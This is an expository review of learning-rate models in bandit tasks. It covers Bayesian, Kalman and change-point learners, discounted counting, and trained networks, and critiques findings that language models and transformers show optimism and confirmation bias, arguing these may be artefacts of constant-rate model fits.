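Any constant learning rate between 0 and 1 is optimal for some amount of drift. A rate of 0.3, for example, is optimal when the noise variance is about 7.8 times the drift variance. If a learner's expectations are unknown, a good fit at 0.3 therefore can't show whether it uses a delta rule or is a Bayesian that expects that much drift. The Bayesian account is much easier to falsify if researchers have trained the network on a known amount of drift. With a drift variance of 1 and a noise variance of 12, the optimal rate settles at 0.25, so a network that settles at 0.4 isn't optimal.

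The match is less exact in ordinary bandits for two reasons. First, their outcomes are wins and losses, which are not Gaussian. Piray and Daw also developed a version of their model for such outcomes, but they had to approximate because the hidden state no longer has a simple relationship to what the learner sees. Second, a machine's average can drift while nobody is pulling it, as *Dynamic prefrontal coupling coordinates adaptive decision-making* notes of the Kalman filter for bandits. If the machine in the example has taken six steps since its last pull, the predicted variance is 3 + 6 = 9 and the gain is 9/21, or 0.43. The best learning rate for that machine is therefore well above the 0.25 that is best for one the player pulls on every step.

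The speed of the drift, v, may also change. Piray and Daw handle this with a second error-correcting rule, which raises the estimate of v when the average seems to have moved further than expected and lowers it otherwise. The learning rate then rises and falls with this estimate.

### Sudden changes

A machine's odds can also stay the same for a while and then jump. A learner who knew when the last jump happened would average the outcomes since then and ignore earlier ones. If the time of the last jump is unknown, exact Bayesian inference requires considering every possible time, which takes a lot of computation.

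Nassar's thesis contains a simpler approximation, which he, Robert Wilson, Benjamin Heasly and Joshua Gold first published in 2010. It keeps a single expected run length, the number of observations since the last jump. Jepma, Murphy and colleagues (2016), in *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment*, use the same model and express its learning rate through two quantities:

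learning rate = Ω + (1 − Ω) × τ

Ω is the probability that a jump has just happened. If it has, only the latest observation is relevant, and the rate should be 1. If it hasn't, the observation should join the running average, at a rate of τ = 1/(run length + 1). The formula weights the two cases by their probabilities. Bayes' rule supplies Ω:

Ω = H × U / (H × U + (1 − H) × N)

H is the chance of a jump on any trial, U is the probability density of the observation if a jump has happened, and N is its density if nothing has changed.

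In the 2010 experiment, people predicted the next number in a series between 0 and 300. The numbers varied around a mean that jumped on about 4% of trials. If the standard deviation around the mean is 10 and the learner has seen nine numbers since the last jump, a prediction error of 10 gives a learning rate of 0.11, barely above the 0.10 of a plain average. An error of 30 gives 0.26, 40 gives 0.85, and 50 gives almost exactly 1. After that, if the series stays near its new mean, the rate falls to about 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4. No constant rate can match this pattern. Wilson and colleagues illustrate the problem with a stock whose average price jumps from $10 to $20. At a constant rate of 0.2, the estimate is on average still more than $3 too low after five days. A much higher rate would correct the estimate sooner but would make it overreact to noise the rest of the time.

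In their 2010 study, Nassar and his colleagues calculated learning rates directly from thirty people's predictions. The rates on individual trials ranged from 0 to 1, and each person's average fell between 0.07 and 0.71. Rates tended to be higher when an error was large compared with the noise, although the correlation was only 0.15. They rose after jumps and then declined over many trials. The researchers concluded that a fixed learning rate did not validly describe this behaviour.

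When outcomes are wins and losses, the learning rate rises less after a change, because one loss is weak evidence that the odds have changed. Foucault and Meyniel compared position tracking with probability tracking in 96 people, who moved a slider as each observation appeared. When people were tracking a position, their learning rate rose to nearly 1 on the first observation after a jump. When they were tracking a probability, it rose less and for longer, and was still above its earlier level at the eighth observation. In both tasks, the average time course of the learning rate correlated at 0.99 with the optimal one. A researcher who looks for a sharp spike in a bandit player's learning rate could therefore miss a learner that responds optimally to sudden changes.

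The sliders matter because choices alone do not reveal the estimate behind them. From choices, a researcher can usually fit only an average learning rate, which can be misleading. In the first experiment of *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*, fifty people repeatedly dropped a cage where they expected crabs to appear, so how far they moved the cage showed their learning rates. The rates fell over each block of ten drops. Yet in the study's model comparison, delta rules with constant rates scored better than Kalman filters, whose rates do fall. A model that adjusts its rate in response to prediction errors scored best.

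A combination of fixed-rate rules can also produce an adaptive effective rate. Wilson and colleagues approximate the Bayesian solution by running several delta rules side by side, each with its own constant rate, and shifting weight between them as the likely run length changes. (*Correction*, by Wilson, Nassar and colleagues (2018), reports an error that changed some of the results in the original paper.) The pattern of effective rates therefore describes what a learner does with evidence but does not identify the algorithm it uses.

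### Discounted counts

A simpler way to cope with change is to forget gradually. The learner still counts wins and pulls, but before adding each new outcome it multiplies both totals by a discount factor d, a little below 1:

W′ = d × W + r and N′ = d × N + 1

The estimate is W/N. Because d × N equals N′ − 1, the update is again a delta rule:

m′ = m + (r − m) / N′

N levels off at 1/(1 − d), where discounting removes as much as each new pull adds, so the learning rate settles at 1 − d. With d = 0.9, the learner ends up with the equivalent of ten observations and a rate of 0.1. If it begins with one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, its first three rates are 0.36, 0.28 and 0.24, and its twentieth is 0.11.

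This version discounts its prior along with the real outcomes. If the learner instead keeps the imaginary win and loss at full strength and discounts only real outcomes, the rate settles at 1/12, or 0.083, and each update also pulls the estimate slightly towards 0.5. This difference matters less as d approaches 1.

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* fits two models to people's judgements of an automated adviser, one that counts the adviser's correct and incorrect answers and one that follows a delta rule. Discounted counting links the two models. It is ordinary counting when the discount factor d is 1, and when d is below 1 it becomes a constant-rate delta rule as the number of observations grows. If a discounted Bayesian and a delta rule agree once the discounted count has levelled off, they will continue to agree whatever the adviser does next, so only their early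 updates can distinguish them. This also matters for language models, whose updating researchers have described as discounted counting.

Discounting handles sudden jumps only approximately, because it discards old evidence at the same rate whether or not anything surprising has happened. Its advantage is that it requires storing only two totals, not a list of possible jump times.

### What one value and one rate leave out

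A Bayesian learner tracks how uncertain its estimate is, while a delta rule stores only the estimate. The difference shows when two machines both have an estimated payout of 0.5, but the player has never tried one and has seen the other pay on 50 of 100 pulls. After a win, a Bayesian with a uniform prior moves to 0.667 for the new machine and 0.505 for the familiar one. A delta rule with α = 0.3 moves to 0.65 for both. *Confidence of probabilistic predictions modulates the cortical response to pain* also contrasts Bayesian updates, whose size depends on confidence, with the delta rule's constant weighting. A settled Kalman filter is the exception. Its uncertainty is the same before every observation, so it updates with a constant learning rate, as a delta rule does.

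The missing uncertainty also affects choices. In the previous section's example, the best choice for a player with two pulls left was to try the unknown machine B first, even though machine A pays 55% of the time. Suppose B has instead paid on 50 of 100 pulls. One more win would raise its estimate only to 0.505, so the player would return to A whatever happened. Trying B first would therefore give 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05 expected payouts, against 1.10 from playing A twice. The estimated values are 0.55 and 0.50 in both cases, but the best choice differs, so no rule that uses only those two values can get both right, whatever its learning rate and inverse temperature.

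Godara identifies a case where this problem disappears. If the player sees both machines' outcomes on every trial, every choice gives the same information, so the optimal player picks the machine with the higher estimate. The player then needs only one value per machine to choose, but still needs a count to update that value correctly.

A standard delta rule also fails when the machines are linked, with payout probabilities of p and 1 − p. With a uniform prior over p, five straight wins on A should raise A's estimate to 6/7 and lower B's to 1/7, but the standard rule leaves B's at 0.5. A researcher who knows about the link can fix this by entering every win on one machine as a loss on the other. Both estimates then follow a delta rule with a rate of 1/(n + 3), where n now counts all pulls. Where the relationship is less regular, one pull may change several estimates by different amounts,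 and the ratio of update to prediction error is undefined for a machine whose outcome the learner did not see.

The table lists the optimal effective rate in each setting. The verdicts apply only to estimates, so a delta rule can be "exact" without exploring optimally.

| Environment | Optimal effective learning rate | Is a constant rate right? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed odds, uniform prior | 1/(n + 3), falling towards 0 | Wrong |
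| Fixed odds, two known kinds of machine | Depends on how sure the learner is of the kind, and can rise again | Wrong |
| Gaussian drift, machine observed every trial | Settles at a constant, such as 0.25 | Exact once settled |
| Gaussian drift, machine observed irregularly | Higher after a longer gap | Close if the gaps are short |
| Drifting probability of a win | Varies somewhat with the estimate and its uncertainty | Close if the drift is steady |
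| Sudden jumps, numerical outcomes | Jumps towards 1, then about 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | Wrong |
| Sudden jumps, wins and losses | Rises moderately for several observations | Close at best |
| Any setting where the learner discounts its counts (not always optimal) | Settles at or near 1 − d | Exact once settled, if the prior fades too |
| Two linked machines with fixed odds | 1/(n + 3), with n counting pulls of both | Wrong, and the unpulled machine needs updating too |

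## Learning rates fitted to networks trained to be optimal

If a trained network learns as a Bayesian would, its effective learning rate should be higher when the odds change often than when they change rarely. Wang and colleagues tested this in their 2016 experiment with changing payouts. The odds of two linked machines jumped rarely in some episodes and often in others, and the network could tell which kind of episode it was in only from its own wins and losses. The researchers had frozen its weights, so any adjustment had to happen in its activity.

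### Fitted rates that follow volatility

The researchers fitted delta rules to the network's choices in blocks of ten episodes, with each block either all calm or all volatile. Models that estimated a learning rate for each block scored better than models that held it at 0.5, and the estimates were higher in the volatile blocks. The researchers then repeated the analysis on a delta-rule learner with a constant rate of 0.5. Estimating the rate for each block brought no improvement, and the estimates matched the true value. So the network's higher rates were not a side effect of fitting a delta rule to volatile episodes. The network also earned more reward than this learner, even though 0.5 was the best constant rate for the mix of episodes.

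One estimate per ten episodes can't show whether the rate changes within an episode. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) tracked the rate within episodes, using a task that Behrens and colleagues had given to people. They trained a network of 48 LSTM units for 40,000 episodes, then froze its weights. In some test episodes, a machine's odds stayed at 25% or 75% for 100 trials, then switched between 20% and 80% every 25 trials. In others, the volatile period came first. They fitted a delta rule to a ten-trial window, which they moved forward one trial at a time. Trials before the window still contributed to the estimated values.

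Across eight training runs, the fitted learning rates were higher in volatile periods, as Behrens and colleagues had found in people. About 37% of the network's units tracked the volatility.

Wang and colleagues also fitted the delta rule to the choices of a Bayesian agent, which did exact inference over the possible odds and volatilities and had no learning-rate parameter. The fits to the network's choices are good evidence that it did not learn at a constant rate. But we can't tell from these fits whether the network was doing something like Bayesian inference or running a delta rule whose rate another process adjusted, since both would learn faster in volatile periods.

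### Networks that report their estimates

A learning rate is easier to measure when the learner outputs its estimate. In *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction in stochastic, changing, and structured environments*, Foucault and Meyniel (2021) trained small recurrent networks to predict sequences of zeros and ones. The probability of a one was hidden, and at each step it had a 1 in 75 chance of jumping to a new value between 0 and 1. The researchers could calculate the Bayesian prediction and each network's effective learning rate at every step.

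Their main networks had 11 units with gating, which lets a network's current state control how strongly its memory and inputs affect the next state. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is the Bayesian optimum, these networks averaged 99%. Delta rules reached roughly 90%. Discounted counting reached roughly 95% in the version that keeps one imaginary observation of each kind at full strength.

The learning rates differed much more than these scores did. After a jump in the hidden probability, the optimal rate rose to a peak and then declined. The gated networks' rate peaked at the same time and almost as high. The delta rule's rate was constant by construction, and the rate for discounted counting barely changed. A constant rate therefore described the networks' learning poorly, even though a constant-rate learner could score about nine tenths of the way from chance to the optimum.

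Foucault and Meyniel also investigated what controlled the networks' learning rate. They could read out a measure of certainty from the gated networks' activity, with a typical correlation of 0.82 with the certainty of the Bayes-optimal learner. They then altered the activity to change this readout without changing the current prediction. Lowering the certainty made the network learn more from the next observation, and raising it made the network learn less. This is much stronger evidence about the mechanism than a fitted learning rate, because a standard delta rule has no stored certainty to alter. But the evidence comes from tiny recurrent networks that only made predictions, and a transformer trained to earn reward might learn differently.

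### Three tasks in simulated casinos

Schubert and colleagues trained a transformer to earn reward, and they drew the boldest conclusion from a learning-rate fit. They took three tasks from experiments in which people had seemed to learn more from good news than from bad, then gave the tasks to language models and to small transformers trained for the purpose. The tasks were set in casinos, each with two slot machines whose odds were fixed.

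| | Own outcome only | Both outcomes | Free and forced choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casinos | 4, visited in random order | 16, one at a time | 12, one at a time |
| Trials per casino | 24 | 40 | 40, or 80 with forced trials |
| Odds of winning | 25% or 75% for each machine | 90% and 60%, or 40% and 10% | 90% and 60%, or 40% and 10% |
| What the player sees | The chosen machine's outcome | In half the casinos, the other machine's outcome too | In half the casinos, also the results of forced trials |
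| Models compared | One learning rate or two | Four learning rates or two | Four learning rates or three |

On forced trials, the player had no say in which machine was played. The prompts for the language models described these trials as someone else's turn, and they covered both machines equally often. (The second task included forced trials too, but the researchers left them out of that analysis.)

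The transformers received their previous action and its reward, along with details such as the trial number and, in the first task, the casino. The researchers trained them for 5,000 episodes with a standard reinforcement learning method, drawing each machine's win probability uniformly between 0 and 1 at the start of each episode. Training included a bonus for varied choices, which fell to zero by the halfway point, to keep the network from settling on a poor strategy too early. The researchers froze the weights before testing.

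All the fitted models were delta rules with a softmax choice rule. For the first task, a model with a single learning rate was compared with one that had separate rates for positive and negative prediction errors. For the second task, the larger model had separate rates for positive and negative errors on the chosen machine and another two for the unchosen one. The smaller model had one rate for outcomes that favoured the choice, meaning a better result than expected on the chosen machine or a worse one on the other, and one rate for outcomes that counted against it. For the third task, both models had two rates for free choices, but one had two rates for forced trials as well and the other had only one.

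Schubert and colleagues turned the BIC scores into posterior probabilities:

posterior probability of model m = exp(−BIC_m / 2) / (sum of exp(−BIC / 2) over the models compared)

They calculated this for each simulated run and averaged the results. For the transformer trained on the first task, the two-rate model had an average posterior probability of 0.97, and the fitted learning rate was larger for positive errors than for negative ones. (The preprint by Schubert and colleagues had put the probability at 0.99.) In a single run with 96 choices, the extra learning rate adds a penalty of ln(96), or 4.6 BIC points. To reach 0.97 despite this penalty, the two-rate model has to make each choice about 6% more probable on average, so a clear preference for the model can reflect a small difference per choice.

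In the second task, the asymmetry reversed for the unchosen machine, where the transformer seemed to learn more from negative errors than from positive ones. Psychologists call this pattern confirmation bias, and it was more pronounced in the transformer than in the language model. The smaller model, with one learning rate for confirming outcomes and one for disconfirming outcomes, again scored better.

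For the third task, the three-rate model had a posterior probability of 0.85, which Schubert and colleagues took as a sign that the network learned symmetrically from forced trials. But the BIC penalizes extra parameters, so it favors the simpler model when both fit about equally well. With 240 free choices per run in the casinos with forced trials, the three-rate model would score about 0.94 if a fourth learning rate did not improve the fit. A result of 0.85 therefore means that the fourth rate usually did not improve the fit enough to offset the penalty. It does not establish that wins and losses on forced trials had equal weight.

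### The language-model results

The main language model was Claude-1.2, which is now old. In the first task, the two-rate model had a posterior probability of 0.94, with fitted rates of 0.86 for positive errors and 0.08 for negative ones. The preprint listed the language model as Claude v1.3 and gave rates of 0.87 and 0.10. In the third task, the rates for free choices were 0.36 and 0.08 in the final paper and 0.35 and 0.08 in the preprint.

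Learning rates of 0.86 for wins and 0.08 for losses are extremely asymmetric. Suppose two machines both start with a value of 0.5, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. One win raises a machine's value to 0.93, and it then takes eight losses in a row for that value to fall below the untried machine's. Such rates are one way to describe a player who finds a machine that pays and keeps returning to it. People in the original experiment showed a similar but milder asymmetry.

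Schubert and colleagues found the asymmetry in seven more language models, including GPT-4, Claude-3 Haiku and four versions of Llama-2. In the Llama-2 family, the gap between the two rates was about 0.21 larger in the chat versions, which developers had trained further on human feedback. It was about 0.27 smaller in the 70-billion-parameter models than in the 7-billion-parameter ones. This comparison included only four models, so it is weak evidence about other families. Researchers have since fitted newer language models, and this report covers those results later.

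### Does the fit show that optimism is rational?

Schubert and colleagues used the trained transformer to explain the language model's behaviour. Earlier work had suggested that asymmetric updating can earn more reward, but they considered that work limited because it examined only a restricted class of models. A transformer trained on the task can learn any strategy it can represent. If training makes it approximately Bayes-optimal and its choices still look asymmetric, then the asymmetry would seem to be rational. They concluded that asymmetric updating is rational in these tasks.

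They did not measure whether the transformer was optimal. They trained it until its performance converged and relied on earlier work, by Mikulik and colleagues and by Ortega and colleagues, for the claim that such agents are approximately Bayes-optimal. The transformer lost less reward than either Claude or people in all three tasks, but it could still be some way from the optimum.

Other trained networks have fallen short of the optimum. When Wang and colleagues tested their 2016 networks on independent machines with fixed odds, even the best five of 100 training set-ups did worse than Gittins indices, although they beat Thompson sampling. Foucault and Meyniel found that removing the gates from their 11-unit networks left them about six times further from the optimum, despite an extensive search for good training settings. Some of Lange and Sprekeler's networks never learned to explore when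 they should have, which is another reason not to treat convergence as proof of optimality.

It is also not entirely clear what the casino transformers were optimising. The main text gives the goal as the plain sum of rewards, but the appendix describes a sum discounted by a factor of 0.8 per trial, so that a reward ten trials ahead counts about a tenth as much as one now. The difference matters most in the first task, where visits to the four casinos are mixed together. On average, the next visit to the same casino has a weight of 0.5, the one after it 0.25, and so on, so all later visits together count only as much as the present one.

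With these weights, a player has little reason to explore. Suppose one machine is known to pay 60% of the time and the other is new, with every payout probability equally likely. Staying with the known machine is worth 1.20 weighted wins, while trying the new one first is worth only 1.14, even with the best possible play afterwards. But if 24 visits remain and all count equally, trying the new machine once and staying with it only if it pays wins 15.1 times on average, against 14.4 for staying with the known machine. A network that perfectly maximised the discounted reward would therefore stick with familiar machines too often to maximise its total wins over the whole task.

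(Discounting does less harm in the volatility experiments of Wang and colleagues. Their machines were linked, so each pull gave the same information whichever machine the player chose.)

A more basic objection is that a Bayesian facing fixed odds has the same learning rate after a win as after a loss, whatever its prior. This conflicts most clearly with the casino results where the player saw both outcomes. Exploration has no value there, so with an even prior, the best strategy is to pick the machine with more wins. Yet the transformer's fitted rates showed confirmation bias in this case. Either the network did not learn optimally, or the fitted rates do not describe how an optimal player updates. Godara's work supports the second explanation, because fitting constant rates to an unbiased learner can make it look biased.

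The network may also have had biased value estimates and still chosen well. Training for reward only penalises bad choices, so a network can overestimate the value of both machines without losing reward, as long as it ranks them correctly. The asymmetry would then be harmless, but calling it rational would suggest that it helps.

Asymmetry can help a learner that is restricted to constant rates. Schubert and colleagues cite simulations by Lefebvre and colleagues in which an optimism bias was best when rewards were rare and a pessimism bias was best when they were common. The reason is visible in the value at which a two-rate learner settles on average:

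V = p × α⁺ / (p × α⁺ + (1 − p) × α⁻)

With α⁺ = 0.4 and α⁻ = 0.1, the learned values of machines that pay 10% and 40% of the time settle at 0.31 and 0.73. The gap between them grows from 0.30 to 0.42, which makes the better machine easier to pick out. For machines that pay 60% and 90% of the time, the values settle at 0.86 and 0.97, and the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.12. The casino transformers were trained on payout probabilities spread evenly from low to high, so this effect alone gives no reason to favour optimism over pessimism.

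More importantly, these simulations show only which delta rule is best. The point of training a transformer was to get beyond delta rules, but Schubert and colleagues fitted only delta rules to its choices. They mention in a footnote that other researchers have used Bayesian models for such tasks, but did not fit one themselves. Their posterior probabilities add up to 1 across the models compared, so one of the delta rules was bound to look fairly probable. In a run where the two-rate model had a posterior probability of 0.97, adding a Bayesian model that scored 10 BIC points better would have lowered that probability to below 0.01. The published comparison doesn't show whether a Bayesian model would have scored that much better.

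Schubert and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They write that "another auxiliary computational process" could explain the learning rates, but add that experiments with people had not yet substantiated the rival interpretations. They also leave open whether the asymmetry would persist in tasks where it reduces reward.

They propose two tests inside a language model. The first disables the neurons that encode negative prediction errors to see whether the optimism bias grows. The second swaps the activity of the neurons for positive and negative errors to see whether optimism turns into pessimism. Both tests assume that such neurons exist. Searching for them would itself be informative, because a network that counts wins and losses doesn't need to compute prediction errors. If researchers found them, an intervention like Foucault and Meyniel's could show whether the network uses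 them to learn.

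## How a constant-rate fit finds bias in an unbiased learner

A learner whose learning rate falls as evidence builds up can look biased when a researcher fits constant rates to its choices. Godara showed this by simulating Bayesian players. Each player faced two machines with fixed odds and saw both outcomes on every trial. It started from a uniform prior, counted wins and losses, and played the machine with the higher estimate. Godara then fitted the choices as a psychologist would fit a person's, using a delta rule with four constant learning rates, as in the second casino task.

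The fitted rates showed confirmation bias even though the simulated players had none. Their learning rate was 1/(n + 3) after both wins and losses. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues had found the same pattern in people (*Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, 2017) and took it as evidence that people give more weight to outcomes that support their choices.

### Why rare switching looks like bias

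Godara's explanation is about switching, meaning how often a player changes machines from one trial to the next. The analysis uses two machines with the same payout probability p, so that any preference between them comes from luck or bias. Let D(t) be half the average squared gap between the two estimates after t trials. For the Bayesian player,

D(t+1) = (1 − a)² × D(t) + p(1 − p) × a², with a = 1/(t + 3)

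The first term shrinks the existing gap, because both estimates move towards the same true value. The second term adds the effect of luck, since one machine may pay on a trial when the other does not. For p = 0.5, D starts at 0 and is then 0.028, 0.031, 0.030 and 0.028. The solution to the recursion is D(t) = p(1 − p) × t/(t + 2)². The table also gives the chance that the player's next choice differs from its last one, if the player always picks the higher estimate and breaks ties at random.

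| Trials seen | D | Typical gap between estimates | Next learning rate | Chance of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.24 | 1/4 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.25 | 1/5 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.24 | 1/6 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.028 | 0.24 | 1/7 | 21% |
| 12 | 0.015 | 0.17 | 1/15 | 12% |
| 23 | 0.009 | 0.14 | 1/26 | 9% |

Chance creates a gap between the machines' estimates within the first two trials, and the gap then closes slowly. Each new outcome moves the estimates less than the one before, so the machine with the higher estimate usually stays ahead. Godara also simulated an unbiased learner whose learning rate drops from 0.1 to 0.01 at trial 25. It immediately switches machines less often, then gradually switches more again as the gap shrinks.

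A delta rule with one constant rate α has trouble matching this. Its D settles at p(1 − p) × α/(2 − α), so the typical gap between the two machines' estimates is 0.16 for α = 0.1 and 0.30 for α = 0.3. With an inverse temperature of 5, the model picks the machine with the higher estimate about 69% of the time at α = 0.1 and 82% at α = 0.3. Even if the same machine always had the higher estimate, the model would switch on about 43% of trials at the lower rate and 30% at the higher one. Raising the learning rate widens the gap, but it also makes the machines trade places more often.

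Biased rates avoid this trade-off. Suppose the model has a rate of 0.4 for outcomes that support its choice and 0.1 for outcomes that count against it. If it keeps playing one of two machines that both pay half the time, its value for that machine settles around 0.8 and its value for the other around 0.2. At the same inverse temperature, this gap of 0.6 makes the model pick its favourite 95% of the time and switch on about 9% of trials, much like the Bayesian player near the end of 24 trials. From those values, the favourite changes only after five trials in a row on which it loses and the other machine wins. Godara uses an approximation to the average behaviour of such learners to derive the general result that more confirmation bias widens the gap and reduces switching, especially at higher inverse temperatures.

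A learner can switch less often than an unbiased learner with a constant rate either because its learning rate falls over time or because its rate is constant but biased. When the fitted model cannot lower its rate, its best-fitting parameters tend to include a bias.

The fit can also come out unbiased, though. When both outcomes are visible, the Bayesian player picks the machine with more wins. An unbiased delta rule with α = 0.001 keeps almost the same tally, because after 24 trials the first outcome still has 98% of the weight of the last. An inverse temperature of 10,000 would turn a lead of a single win into a near-certain choice, so this model would reproduce the player's choices almost perfectly without any bias. Whether a fit to such a player finds bias must therefore depend partly on how high the inverse temperature can go. Schubert and colleagues fitted the casino transformers with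 a prior that made values in the thousands extremely improbable, which all but ruled out this unbiased solution.

### Refitting the human data

Godara also reanalyzed data from Palminteri and colleagues. In the experiment with both outcomes visible, 20 people each made 192 choices, 24 for each of eight pairs of options. In some pairs both options were rewarded equally often, in some one option was clearly better, and in some the odds swapped halfway through. Palminteri and colleagues had compared only delta rules. The best-fitting model had one learning rate for confirming outcomes and another for disconfirming ones, with a mean BIC of 155 against 179 for a single rate. Godara added a Bayesian learner whose only free parameter is the inverse temperature.

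| Model | Free parameters | Mean negative log-likelihood | Mean BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 9.5 | 22.1 |
| Confirmation model (two rates) | 3 | 6.9 | 23.3 |
| One constant rate | 2 | 9.1 | 24.6 |
| Full model (four rates) | 5 | 6.1 | 28.2 |

Lower is better in both of the last two columns. The Bayesian learner has the best mean BIC, and it also had the best BIC for most of the participants. But the full model predicts the choices best if parameters cost nothing, and the Bayesian learner predicts them worst. The scores also vary widely between people, with standard deviations of 10 to 13 points, while only 1.2 points separate the top two models. (Much of that variation probably reflects how predictable each person was, which affects all the models' scores. The differences within each person would be more informative.)

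The ranking depends heavily on the penalty. The confirmation model's better fit improves its BIC by 5.2 points, but the penalty for its two extra parameters is 6.4. That penalty, 3.2 points per parameter, is based on 24 choices, although each person made 192. If people keep the same learning rates throughout the experiment, the penalty should be 10.5 points, applied once, while the improvement in fit adds up over all eight pairs. The total improvement would be smaller than eight times 5.2, because one set of rates would fit eight pairs less well than eight separate sets. But the confirmation model would rank higher if the total were just over a quarter of eight times 5.2.

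Godara concludes that fits would probably find less confirmation bias in people if the models allowed learning rates to fall, and that a hybrid with both falling rates and some bias might describe people best. Godara does not conclude that people are Bayesian, and notes that there is no straightforward way to penalise complexity. This seems right. The refit shows that an unbiased learner is a serious alternative, which the original comparison could not have revealed.

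People's behaviour after a swap in the odds doesn't settle whether they are biased either. Palminteri and colleagues found that participants with a stronger fitted bias did worse after the swap, and described the bias as maladaptive in this task. But a Bayesian who expects fixed odds would also do badly. Before the swap, one option paid 83% of the time and the other 17%, so after 12 trials the player would typically have seen ten wins on one and two on the other. The totals would take about another 12 trials to draw level, and by then the block is over.

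Two other studies of people support Godara's concern. *Learning From Success or Failure?* examines the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw cards from decks with different gains and losses. Fitting a model with constant learning rates produced a positivity bias, even after the analysis accounted for people's tendency to repeat choices. The bias disappeared when the rates could change over time. The fits did not show which model was right, since 55 participants were fit better by constant rates and 54 by changing ones. *Devaluation of Unchosen Options* examines people's tendency to stick to one of several equally good options. A Bayesian model in which hidden reward rates can change predicted their choices better than a delta rule with asymmetric rates.

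### Repeating choices out of habit

Rare switching can also have a cause that has nothing to do with outcomes. A player may simply tend to repeat itself, which psychologists call perseveration. Kentaro Katahira showed in 2018 that this tendency, too, can produce a false asymmetry. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, describe a way to model it. Alongside its value V, each option has a choice trace C. After every choice, the chosen option's trace moves a fraction τ of the way towards 1, and the other's moves the same fraction towards 0. Both values and traces then enter the choice rule:

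P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (V_A − V_B) − φ × (C_A − C_B)))

The parameter φ sets the strength of the habit. For example, with τ = 0.3, three choices of A in a row raise A's trace from 0 to 0.66. If φ is 1.5 and both options have the same value, the player then picks A again 73% of the time, regardless of the rewards A has given.

Such a player often returns to a machine that has just lost. A model without a choice trace can fit this behavior only through the values, most easily with a small learning rate for losses. Sugawara and Katahira simulated players with equal learning rates of 0.5 and φ = 1.5. Fitting the standard asymmetric model to the simulated choices produced a positivity bias when the players saw one outcome per trial and a confirmation bias when they saw both. Conversely, fitting a model with a habit but no asymmetry gives a false estimate of habit for players that learn asymmetrically.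 In these simulations, a hybrid model with both components could distinguish the two.

Sugawara and Katahira then fitted the hybrid to people. In their own online experiment, with 143 participants in each feedback condition, the apparent asymmetry disappeared. In the data of Palminteri and colleagues, the positivity bias disappeared and the confirmation bias shrank greatly but remained statistically significant. Palminteri and colleagues had tried a model with perseveration, but it accounted for only the most recent choice, which was too short a history. In an older dataset from Yael Niv and others, a bias toward learning more from losses than from wins remained even with the hybrid.

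Even the hybrid can show a bias that isn't there. In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran fitted each participant in ten published experiments with a model that had a habit but equal learning rates. They simulated 1,001 players from each participant's fitted parameters, then fitted the hybrid to the simulated choices. The fits showed a false confirmation bias in nearly every experiment. This was partly because the records were short, and partly because the usual prior on φ pulls estimates of the habit towards zero, so differences in the learning rates account for some of the repetition. Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore compared the bias fitted to real people with the false bias that a habit alone would produce. Some published biases failed this stricter test, but the asymmetry across all the studies was still significant.

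That result makes it hard to dismiss human confirmation bias as purely an artefact of habit. It does not rule out Godara's explanation, because the simulated players used as a baseline had constant learning rates. An unbiased person whose learning rate falls over time could produce the same result.

### When a real asymmetry earns more

The fitted asymmetry could also be real and useful. Romain Cazé and Matthijs van der Meer showed in 2013 that when a learner sees only the outcomes of its own choices, the bias that earns the most reward depends on how common rewards are. When the learner also sees the outcome of the option it didn't choose, confirmation bias helps in a much wider range of conditions. In *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022) simulated learners on 45 pairs of payout probabilities. When choices were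 noisy, learners with a confirmation bias typically earned more than unbiased ones.

Godara suggests that results like these arise because the simulations assume constant learning rates. That can't be the whole explanation, because Lefebvre and colleagues also tested an unbiased learner whose rate falls as 1/t. Over 1,024 trials without choice noise, this learner earned only about 0.2% more than the biased one. With choice noise, at inverse temperatures of 10, 5 and 3.3, the biased learner earned 1.6%, 4.6% and 5.5% more. When choices are noisy, a learner that correctly estimates a small difference in value still often chooses the worse machine. A bias exaggerates the difference, so the learner chooses the better machine more often.

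A network trained for reward doesn't have a fixed level of noise in its choices, because training can make its output as decisive as it needs to be. It has little need, then, to distort its estimates to choose reliably. In the noiseless simulations of Lefebvre and colleagues, no biased pair of constant rates did significantly better than the best unbiased pair.

Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, selected parameters by simulated natural selection. Each generation had 1,000 simulated players, who played 160 trials and saw only their own outcomes. The best 5% left two descendants each, and the worst 5% left none. After 200 generations, a positivity bias had evolved in every run in six of the seven environments with stable odds. In the seventh, where the machines paid 45% and 95% of the time, only 36% of runs ended with one. When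 the machines swapped odds 31 times, every run ended with a bias towards learning from losses. A tendency to repeat choices evolved less consistently.

These players could also evolve a high inverse temperature, so the bias's advantage was not simply that it compensated for noise they could not control. But they could not evolve a falling learning rate. Selection found the best constant-rate delta rule for each environment, and that rule may have been biased because the players had no other way to become harder to sway as evidence accumulated. Hoxha and colleagues regard the casino transformers of Schubert and colleagues as converging evidence that positivity bias is adaptive. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the evolved players and the models fitted to the transformers were all constant-rate delta rules.

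Recent work on adaptive confirmation bias doesn't fill this gap, because it uses the term for a bias in choosing which evidence to look at. In *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) ask which source of evidence a person should consult when deciding between two hypotheses. They represent beliefs and observations with quantum probability, which allows for sources of evidence that have no joint probability distribution. In their model, the source that minimises the chance of a wrong decision lies closer to the hypothesis the person already favours, so seeking out confirming evidence could be rational. In a bandit that shows both outcomes on every trial, however, there is no evidence to select, only the question of how much weight to give each outcome.

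### The trained transformer's three results

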